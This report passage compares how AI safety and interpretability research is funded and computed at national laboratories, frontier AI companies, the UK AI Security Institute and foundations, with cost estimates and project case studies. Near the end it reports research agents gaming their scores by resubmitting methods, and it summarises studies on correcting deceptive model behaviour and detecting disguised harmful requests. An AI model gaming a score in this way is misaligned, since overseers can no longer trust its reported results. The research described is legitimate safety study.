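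The categories also don't closely match the difference between project and central funding. "Public" covers everything from a narrow grant to a university's own money, and "private" includes charitable foundations as well as companies. The 1.6-point gap between private and public funding for extending models is therefore not evidence that a laboratory would do more exploratory AI work if it stopped charging time to projects.

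### From university biology to laboratory staff

HHMI's investigators were professors who led their own research groups, typically of 10 to 25 people. Many scientists at the national laboratories work in larger teams, on instruments or computers that several projects share. Giving one of these scientists more freedom may help little if their colleagues still have fixed tasks. The closest equivalent to HHMI's funding would be flexible money for a whole group.

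When funding ends, HHMI's departing investigators can keep doing research for two years, while Berkeley Lab does not pay scientists to do research between assignments. This makes it riskier for Berkeley Lab's scientists to drop a dull project for a promising idea.

Freer funding may produce benefits sooner in machine learning than in biology. HHMI's investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, perhaps because a new biology project can require new animals, equipment and skills. A machine-learning team can run several experiments in a week, so it might benefit within months. If it needs as long as the biologists did, each laboratory's discretionary fund is a weak substitute for HHMI, because the projects it supports normally last no more than three years.

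Machine-learning researchers also need computers. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A flexible salary would not help such researchers much if they had to apply separately for computer time for every larger experiment, as researchers at the laboratories may have to.

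The HHMI study's use of citations is another problem for comparisons with AI safety. A team that searches a model for hidden dangerous behaviour and finds none may have done useful work, but few people will cite the paper, so it could count as a flop by the study's measure.

IFP has suggested an experiment that would come closer to the laboratories' situation. An agency such as NSF could compare fast grants with grants reviewed on its standard timetable, within one part of its programme. DOE could do the same with small computing projects, choosing by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check.

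## What centrally funded AI teams disclose about money and compute

A researcher at a large AI company does not need a sponsor or a project code to start work. The company pays her salary from its general budget, rents or owns the chips she uses, and lets managers decide how much computing each team gets. Companies publish little about those decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed more than its rivals in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Based on its figures, it appears to spend between $3.6 million and $12.5 million a year on research computing for each researcher. The figures don't show how much of this goes to safety or interpretability researchers.

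### Where the money comes from

Anthropic pays for research with money from customers and investors. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, more than half of those expenses. Personnel cost $3.15 billion, about the same as sales, marketing and partnerships.

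Anthropic's computing bill was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

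Anthropic used most of its computing in the first half of 2026 for research and development (R&D), and estimated that less than a third served customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). But R&D normally includes training the next commercial model, which is closer to building a product than to exploratory research.

The best figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so its researchers had far more chips even though their share of the total fell.

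The table shows how much computing power five companies used at the end of 2025, for research and customers combined. Epoch AI converts each company's mix of chips into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
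| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because both teams belong to companies that also use their chips for advertising, cloud customers and other work. Outsiders can only guess how each company divides its chips among these uses.

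Computing also costs these companies much more than people do. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI found from those accounts that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff in half a year. A national laboratory tracks scientists' hours closely because they make up most of the cost of a small research project, while managers at an AI company ration chips instead because those are the larger expense.

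### Who divides the computing

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in a 2025 interview how the company allocated computing. Chief executive Sam Altman and the head of applications, Fidji Simo, decided how much went to research and how much to products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects, and a small operations team reassigned chips when a project wound down. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because every team wanted more than it got.

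Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said in a podcast later that year that he and the chief scientist went through about 300 projects every month or two and ranked them. With a review like this, a company can move computing power to a promising idea within weeks, whereas an American scientist who misses the annual deadline for the largest supercomputer competition may wait more than a year. The company can also take computing power away just as quickly, and a low-ranked team may have no written award to cite in its defense.

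Both men were describing their own decisions, and neither gave figures for how long researchers wait or how many requests managers refuse. A researcher with a small allowance could perhaps start an experiment the same day. For a larger experiment, she would have to persuade a manager, which probably also takes some writing, even if it isn't called a proposal.

### Computing per researcher at Anthropic

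A rough average needs three numbers: the annual cost of computing, the share that goes to R&D and the number of researchers.

computing per researcher = annual computing cost × R&D share ÷ number of researchers

Only the first is reasonably firm. Doubling the bill for the first half of 2026 gives $17.9 billion a year. This is a conservative estimate because the third quarter cost more than the whole first half, but Anthropic relied that summer on expensive short-term contracts that may not last.

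By Downing's account, the R&D share of computing is above 50 per cent. The calculation uses 70 per cent as the upper value, because some computing may serve neither research nor customers. The middle value of 60 per cent matches Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. That estimate relied on press reports, but its revenue figure of $4.5 billion was close to the $4.585 billion Anthropic later disclosed.

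The number of researchers is the least certain input. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an online digest, puts Anthropic's entire staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. The number who do research is a guess, so the table uses three values. The low column combines the assumptions that make the average smallest, and the high column combines those that make it largest.

| | Low | Middle | High |
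|---|---|---|---|
| Annual computing cost | $17.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Share for R&D | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| R&D computing | $8.9 billion | $10.7 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Researchers, as a share of staff | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Number of researchers | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Computing per researcher | $3.6 million | $7.2 million | $12.5 million |

The low estimate of Anthropic's R&D computing spending comes to $1.8 million per person, even if every employee is counted as a researcher. At the Fermilab rates used earlier, a laboratory scientist costs about $390,000 a year with overhead, so the middle estimate per researcher would cover 18 years of a scientist's time.

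Chip counts support the same conclusion. If Anthropic used half of its chips for R&D, Epoch AI's lowest estimate would work out to about 84 H100s for each of its 5,000 employees. The typical academic AI researcher in the survey that Allen and Taufer cite could use about four processors at a time. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic had fewer than 5,000 employees at the end of 2025, the date of Epoch AI's estimate, and the academics' processors may have been older models.

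Laboratory scientists who win supercomputer time can get much more compute than the academics, but a company can keep chips available for its researchers' next ideas.

### What a safety team receives

The average is a poor guide to any particular team. Epoch AI found that final training runs of new models accounted for only a small share of spending on R&D computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, though a single run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Frontier companies have many plausible directions to explore, so they spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work.

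That is encouraging for exploratory research in general, but most of those experiments are presumably about making models more capable or cheaper to run. Suppose that Anthropic had an interpretability team of 50 people and spent the middle estimate of $10.7 billion a year on R&D computing:

- With 1 per cent of it, the team would have $107 million, or $2.1 million for each member.
- With 0.1 per cent, it would have $10.7 million, or about $215,000 each.
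- To match the company's average of $7.2 million per researcher, it would need 3.3 per cent.

Any of these shares seems possible. Even the smallest would support a great many experiments on existing models, since such experiments need much less computing than training a new model. A team training its own large models, for instance to compare two training methods, could quickly run short of computing time.

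None of the five companies in the table appears to publish how much money, staff or computing it devotes to safety research. A company could also report a large figure without changing what it does, because it is unclear what counts as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Monitoring customers for misuse may be counted as security. An interpretability tool that helps engineers find a fault could be counted as either safety or product development.

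Documents written for investors are a poor source of this information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company tried to sound as normal as possible in its filing, and played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may spend more on safety than a reader of the filing would expect, but outsiders can't check this without figures for individual teams.

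### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing it had secured to date to working out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It created a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

The words "to date" matter a great deal. They fixed the promise to what OpenAI had in mid-2023, before its computing grew roughly seventeenfold in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the company used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600. If the team had received all of them and kept them, its share of OpenAI's computing would have fallen each year:

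| End of year | OpenAI's computing, in H100s | Share represented by 20,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

The true amount may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, or smaller, if the company meant to spread a fixed quantity of processor time over the four years. An allocation of 20,600 H100s would have been exceptionally large for a safety team.

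The team apparently never got close to receiving the 20 per cent. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. His sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent.

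Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. Leike gave a milder account under his own name, saying the shortage came and went. But the accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI has not published figures that would contradict them.

OpenAI broke up the team that same month, after less than a year, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. In October 2024, it closed a second group, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its small mission alignment team and reassigned the members.

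A DOE project might have been better protected, because moving its money to product development would have required a formal change to the work authorization. The controls that slow the start of new research at a laboratory also make it harder to take money from existing research. OpenAI's promise had no such document, at least in public, and the company could reinterpret the promise or let it lapse without anyone's approval.

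The comparison is less one-sided for individual researchers. Researchers who stayed at OpenAI when their team closed kept their salaries. That security makes it easier to drop unsuccessful research, but it also makes it easier for managers to end work that is going well.

Reorganisations sometimes lead to job losses. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI division. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-established group for basic AI research, but not the new team building its most advanced models.

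### Customers and investors

Safety teams compete for computing with paying customers and other researchers. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) found that even record spending on data centres was not buying enough capacity to meet demand. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than its cloud providers would supply.

This shortage gives research a high opportunity cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion while spending less than a third of its $8.95 billion computing bill on serving customers. Each dollar of computing for customers therefore brought in more than $5 of revenue:

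$16.3 billion ÷ ($8.95 billion ÷ 3) = $5.46

If Anthropic could have sold the capacity at that rate, interpretability experiments that used $100,000 of computing would have cost it at least $546,000 in lost sales. The extra capacity might well have sold for less than the average, and research produces the models that customers pay for. Still, the figure illustrates the commercial pressure the head of a safety team faces when chips are scarce. A missing project code may delay a laboratory scientist's experiment, but the laboratory doesn't lose half a million dollars in sales by letting her run it.

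As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of its board. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements should make it easier for the company to resist shareholders who want less safety research, but its legal duty does not reserve any compute for a particular interest.

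Anthropic also has to pay for computing long before it knows whether customers will want it. Sacra puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion ($16.96 billion for the quarter). About four-fifths of its revenue comes from usage charges, and much of it is not under long-term contract.

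Anthropic does not appear to face an immediate shortage of money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the payments due in the following year. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that money is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier AI computing.

If demand fell, the effect on safety research is unclear. Anthropic would still have to pay for chips that its customers no longer used, and researchers might get to use them. Or managers might give all the spare computing to the next product, hoping to win customers back, and cut the staff who weren't working on it. National laboratories depend on yearly budgets, but they rarely lose sponsors because a competitor has released a better model.

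### A public institute without project sponsors

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it pays its researchers centrally but has no product to sell. It tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to keep them under control. It began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

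In 2025, the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They are civil servants, and the institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000 to attract them. Its leaders set a research agenda and assign people to it, so scientists do not need a separate sponsor for each experiment. The institute has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers and buys more computing from its own budget. The largest of the supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors and also serves many other researchers.

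So a government can pay for AI safety research without making researchers charge every hour to a sponsor's project. Central funding doesn't require a company or a company's wealth. DOE could in principle fund a safety group at a national laboratory in much the same way.

The institute cannot match Anthropic's scale. Its annual budget of £66 million, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, would have covered less than one day of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, which averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. All of Isambard-AI's processors amount to roughly half a per cent of Anthropic's estimated computing at the end of 2025. The institute also depends on companies' cooperation to test models before their release. Neither group's safety researchers have to look for sponsors, so if those at Anthropic get more done, the difference in resources and access could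 easily explain it.

Central funding also left the institute open to changes from above. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its technical work continued, and the change was milder than the closure of OpenAI's team. But in both cases a few people at the top could redirect research without going through a sponsor, a reviewer or a contracting officer.

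Researchers outside the institute still have to write proposals for its money. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and some winners could also get free cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined, and the fund grew to £27 million. The institute announced the first 60 or so grants in February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. DOE's 2024 competition in AI for science took about as long.

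## Safety and interpretability projects under the two funding systems

An interpretability project can need very little computing. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used about 600 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $1,800, roughly what a sponsor would pay for eight hours of a scientist's time at the Fermilab rates used earlier. Any national laboratory could afford it. For research on this scale, a company's advantage is more likely to be that its researchers can start sooner and change their plans more easily.

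### How an interpretability project runs

Pearson-Vogel's team, based at Charles University in Prague, wanted to know whether a language model can tell that someone has interfered with its internal state. An earlier study had found that Anthropic's own models sometimes could. Outsiders cannot look inside those models, so the team used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The basic experiment had three steps:

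1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts about a concept, such as cats, and on neutral prompts. From the difference they built a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that represents the concept.
2. They added this vector to the model's middle layers while it processed the first part of a conversation, and then removed it.
3. They asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

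When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so the experiment looked like a failure. But when they examined the model's later layers, they found a clear signal that faded just before the answer. And when they added to the prompt a document about how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. A team that had checked only the answers to the plain question could reasonably have given up.

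The main experiment covered 24 versions of the prompt, nine concepts and ten versions of each steering vector, or 2,160 combinations. It and a side experiment took about 75 GPU-hours in total, so each combination took at most about two minutes of GPU time on average.

In a less successful side experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected patterns taken from a model that had learned to misbehave. This mostly changed the answers to unrelated, ambiguous questions, so they did not count it as detection. The helpful document had the opposite effect on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

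Only about a fifth of the 600 GPU-hours went into the experiments in the paper. The rest went into preliminary tests, design changes and runs that the team left out. If the team had needed to list its experiments in a proposal a year earlier, it would have had to guess at much of this work.

Sometimes the best decision is to drop a method. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including requests hidden by tricks that the detector had not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents. The group had already put a lot of effort into them.

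A linear probe, a much simpler method that trains a basic classifier directly on the model's internal numbers, was nearly perfect, while detectors built from the autoencoders did clearly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. The researchers retrained the autoencoders on conversations, fine-tuned the existing ones, reset some of their features and added examples from the task. Training on conversations helped but closed only about half the gap. The group then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

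This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other researchers were having similar trouble. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. Neel Nanda later described, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work it could test on practical problems. A centrally funded team can make such a change without revising a sponsor's statement of work, although its managers still have to agree.

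### Where speed matters and where scale does

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides an interpretability project into exploring, understanding, and distilling the findings into something others can use. Speed matters most while researchers are exploring, because each result affects what they try next. Even at Google DeepMind, one of the world's largest users of AI chips, Smith's group avoided very long trick prompts partly because they slowed each round of experiments.

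Scale matters more when a team checks whether a finding holds in other models. Pearson-Vogel's team used ten versions of each vector on its main model, but only three on each of two models with more than twice as many parameters. The checks on the two larger models took 51 GPU-hours, two-thirds as many as the much larger set of experiments on the main model.

Projects that train models need more computing at once. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is a study of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular trait in order to test interpretability tools on them. It used about 192 hours on H100 processors and 62 on older A100s, all rented from a cloud company. One type of training run occupied four H100s for about four hours, so the H100 total would cover about 12 such runs. The total bill was still small, but a researcher with only one H100 would have waited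 most of a day for each run.

### One idea, three ways to pay for it

Suppose a scientist wants to spend two months testing an interpretability method on an open-weight model. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- She works 300 hours and uses 600 GPU-hours.
- At a national laboratory, she earns $150,000 a year and the laboratory charges the overhead rates that Fermilab planned for 2021. A project paid for by LDRD, the laboratory's discretionary fund, is exempt from the general administration and LDRD charges.
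- The LDRD competition follows Brookhaven's calendar for fiscal 2027, and she writes her proposal just before the deadline.
- The sponsor's competition takes as long as DOE's 2024 call in AI for science did from pre-application to announcement, which was 170 days. DOE then needs another 30 days to authorise the work.
- At the company, she costs as much as the average Anthropic employee. The company's personnel bill for the first half of 2026 works out at about $1.26 million a year for each of its roughly 5,000 staff.

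| | Company team | LDRD project | New sponsored project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from written idea to first experiment | 1 (assumed) | 230 | 200 |
| Labour cost | $210,000 | $52,000 | $65,000 |
| Computing | The company's own or rented chips | Laboratory computers or rented processors | Rented processors, or a separate request to a computing centre |
| If the idea fails in week three | She starts on another idea | She tries another method if the project is broad enough | She may adjust the tasks, but a new aim needs DOE's approval |

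The company researcher starts first, even though she costs three to four times as much. Her one-day wait is a guess, because companies don't publish such figures, and it applies only if she already has access to computing. If managers have to rank her request against hundreds of others, she could wait a month or two.

The LDRD figure of 230 days is the best case on that calendar. If ideas occur evenly throughout the year, the average wait is about 410 days. The scientist may also have to fit her idea to priorities that managers set well in advance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described its priorities for fiscal 2027 proposals in a January 2026 strategy, almost nine months before that fiscal year began.

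Some scientists can avoid the competition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2025 Director's Early and Mid-Career Recognition Program* gives winners a cash award and funding to spend about a fifth of their time for a year on research in their area of interest. That is roughly 360 hours, enough for the whole test, though at one day a week the test would take about ten months. The award recognises past achievements, so it doesn't help someone who has just arrived.

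The sponsored column is somewhat artificial, since hardly any sponsor would hold a competition for a project this small. The labour would cost about an eighth of the smallest Genesis Phase I award. In practice the test would be one task within a larger project. If the scientist already had such a project, with money left and a broad enough purpose, she could start the same day, like the company researcher. Her wait therefore depends more on whether she already has a project code that covers the idea than on whether she works for a laboratory or a company.

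Computing is easy to get, and the scientist would do better to rent processors than to apply for supercomputer time. Her 600 hours would be about a tenth of a per cent of the smallest award expected from INCITE, DOE's largest supercomputer competition, even if a supercomputer node did no more work in an hour than one rented processor. If renting a processor cost $10 an hour instead of $3, the total would be $6,000, still less than a tenth of the cost of her labour on the sponsored project.

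By the end of week three, she has used about a third of her hours. If the method has clearly failed, the company researcher can report the result and move on without losing her salary, though her manager may give her computing to someone else. At the laboratory, the test would use about a fifth of the budget of an average Berkeley Lab LDRD project, which received $242,000 in fiscal 2025. What the scientist can do next depends largely on how the project defines its purpose. If the purpose is general, such as finding out how to detect deception in language models, she can try a different method the next day.

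But if the project covers only the method that failed, she has more than five weeks of funding left and little she can properly spend it on. If she stops, she has to find another project code, so she may try to rescue the method instead. Some persistence is healthy. Smith's group tried several kinds of autoencoder before giving up, but the group would have been paid whether or not the method succeeded.

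A delay does not always ruin an idea. Pearson-Vogel's team published work in 2026 that used a model from 2024, and the results were still of interest.

### A Livermore project with known funding

One laboratory project on interpretability has an unusually clear funding record. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) set out to improve sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool that had disappointed Google DeepMind. Four of the six researchers worked at Livermore and two at the University of California, San Diego.

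The researchers trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on a model that processes images. Only about 19 per cent of the features were both easy to understand and useful for steering, which means changing a model's output in a predictable way. Many concepts that users might want were missing. The researchers removed more than half of the features and added a small component trained on concepts that a user chooses. On average, this raised interpretability scores by 32.1 per cent and steering scores by 14.5 per cent. They trained the new component on a single H100 GPU.

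Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge funding from two DOE sources, Livermore's LDRD project 25-SI-001 and a DOE early-career award. The San Diego researchers also had funding from the National Science Foundation, the Army's research laboratory, Intel and a fellowship. Judging by its number, the LDRD project is probably one of Livermore's strategic initiatives and began in fiscal 2025. The researchers do not give the size of either DOE award, but Livermore's strategic initiatives received an average of about $3.4 million each that year. If the project started in October 2024, the paper appeared 14 months later.

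The LDRD project aims to close the gaps between general AI models and specialised scientific tasks, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Interpretability was not its main subject, but the team could evidently study the inside of a model as part of this work. The other award comes from a DOE programme for early-career researchers, which accepts both laboratory employees and untenured university professors (Berkeley Lab, 2026). LDRD also funded Argonne's two projects close to AI safety, so it has supported this kind of research at more than one laboratory.

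A leading conference accepted the paper from Livermore's project for 2026, which shows that a national laboratory can do interpretability work of that standard. It is unclear how long the scientists waited for funding. If they had waited longer, they could have lost their claim to originality, because another group independently developed a similar method for text models at about the same time.

### Philanthropic grants and the overhead gap

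Foundations could in principle pay for safety research that no DOE office wants to fund. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences invited national laboratories to apply to its 2026 programme on trustworthy AI. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, each lasting one to three years. Applicants could also request computing time, credits to use companies' models and help from software engineers. Proposals were due on 17 May, and the funder promised decisions in the summer.

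Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10 per cent. If that means 10 per cent of direct costs, a $1 million grant provides about $909,000 for research and $91,000 for overhead. The table shows how much more money the same research would need at three overhead rates.

| Overhead rate | Full cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (average for laboratories outside NNSA, fiscal 2014) | $1.36 million | $0.36 million |
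| 57% (average official rate at leading universities) | $1.43 million | $0.43 million |
| 100% (labour at Fermilab's planned 2021 rates) | $1.82 million | $0.82 million |

A safety project that spends nearly all its money on people would be close to the last row. The gap is larger when the grant is better suited to a small team of researchers with modest computing needs.

Berkeley Lab can sometimes use royalties and a few other funds to cover overhead that a foundation will not pay, but very little of this money is available, and a deputy director must decide that the research is of particular strategic value. The laboratory has a programme for sponsors that require it to contribute, *LBNL Shared Cost for Research Projects*, which limits the contribution to 5 per cent of the laboratory's annual budget for a project. If the same limit applied to the $1.82 million project, the laboratory could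 contribute about $91,000, a ninth of the shortfall.

The approvals also take time. If a scientist agrees to a foundation's overhead limit without approval, the scientist may have to withdraw the proposal or the laboratory may have to decline the award. Berkeley Lab's rules on charging time prohibit scientists from soliciting gifts, so they have to work through its development office. The laboratory's contract limits contractor-supported research, which includes research funded by philanthropy, to 2 per cent of the money it receives from DOE.

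Universities face a similar shortfall, but some still want the grants. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* advertises another Schmidt programme, for AI interpretability, with awards of $300,000 to $1 million and the same limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has a smaller funding tier for exploratory research and pilot studies, which seems well suited to work that has no sponsor yet. National laboratories can apply too, but any project that Schmidt Sciences pays for must keep to the 10 per cent limit.

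The limit is understandable, because donors want their money to pay for research and a foundation that paid each institution's full rate could support fewer scientists. But the laboratory is not allowed to charge the difference to its other sponsors.

Separate foundations attached to the laboratories make it easier to receive donations, but they do not reduce the cost of a scientist's time. The Livermore Lab Foundation, established in 2016, can channel grants and gifts to research at Livermore, and Berkeley Lab has a similar foundation. Alternatively, a university could take the grant while the laboratory pays its own scientists from LDRD, much as Livermore and San Diego each brought their own funding to their joint project. The two sides would have to keep their tasks separate, since LDRD money cannot add to work that another sponsor already funds.

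Even a foundation may want more certainty than an exploratory project can offer. Schmidt Sciences warns that proposals tend to be uncompetitive if they promise to "explore" something without describing specific experiments and comparisons. But it also wants applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed.

### When compute replaces researchers' hours

AI agents can now do some of this research, at a cost that considerably changes how the laboratories' accounting looks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

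For each of the ten behaviours, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The best-scoring method for each behaviour improved results on this benchmark.

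Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 human researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

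The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers could not see their results and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Still, agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so the humans' choice of starting point added little.

The costs are striking. An agent used about $4 an hour of AI model time, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. A full search would therefore cost at most:

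5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960

One researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. The 150 training runs would add about $225 at the assumed rental price, not counting the computing for the tests. At the Fermilab rates, 240 hours of a scientist's work would cost about $52,000.

The total cost was higher in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which used nine agents to study how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 hours between them over five days and cost $18,000, including computing, or about $22 for each hour an agent worked. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance that the stronger model would have gained from training on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. If both worked eight-hour days, their time would have cost a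 laboratory's sponsor about $24,000.

For a national laboratory, a change like this would move spending from labour to purchases, which carry much less overhead. Suppose a scientist spends a week designing an automated study and checking its results, and the laboratory buys $18,000 of computing and model time. If the laboratory treats the $18,000 as an ordinary purchase under the Fermilab rates, the study costs about $27,600, including $5,200 of overhead. The two-month test in the earlier example would include about $32,500 of overhead. The laboratory's buildings and guards would still cost the same, so if many projects changed, it would have to raise its rates or find other ways to pay for them.

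Stopping would also be easier, because an agent doesn't need a new project code when an idea fails and nobody's salary depends on keeping it busy. But the scientist would still need a funded project before she could buy anything, and the wait would be even longer relative to the work. Under the Brookhaven calendar, she would wait at least 230 days to begin two days of automated work.

Review can be fast. Before each experiment, the agents in the August study had to write a short paper with a method, a motivation and at least five references. Other AI systems checked whether the program matched the description and followed the rules, and had to approve it before it could be scored. The agents produced about 150 scored methods in 240 agent-hours, so each round of proposal, review, training and testing took an average of about 1.6 agent-hours. A laboratory could hardly review spending decisions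 this way, but it might use such checks for individual experiments within a budget that a sponsor had already approved.

Some research speeds up less. In *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems and experts at choosing experiments, the median AI run lasted 48 hours and the median expert worked 67 hours, or just over eight working days. An agent working around the clock would save perhaps a week and a half on a project of that size, much less than most laboratory scientists would save by not having to wait for a new award.

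Cheap experiments can also produce many misleading results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas in Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

A harder problem arises when no reliable score exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that important parts of safety research are difficult to check, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The August study covers only behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. According to that study, some failures will probably appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make each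 experiment much longer and more expensive.

### Work that suits sponsored projects

Good tests become more valuable as experiments become easier to run. Wen and colleagues believe that the main constraint on safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Test sets also need upkeep, because tasks become too easy as models improve. A team that maintains them for years needs steady funding and a stable goal, which are easier to get from a five-year sponsored project than from a company that reorders its priorities every month or two. Annual reports and milestones would do this work little harm, since its purpose does not change with each result. A formal work authorization would help protect it from sudden cuts.

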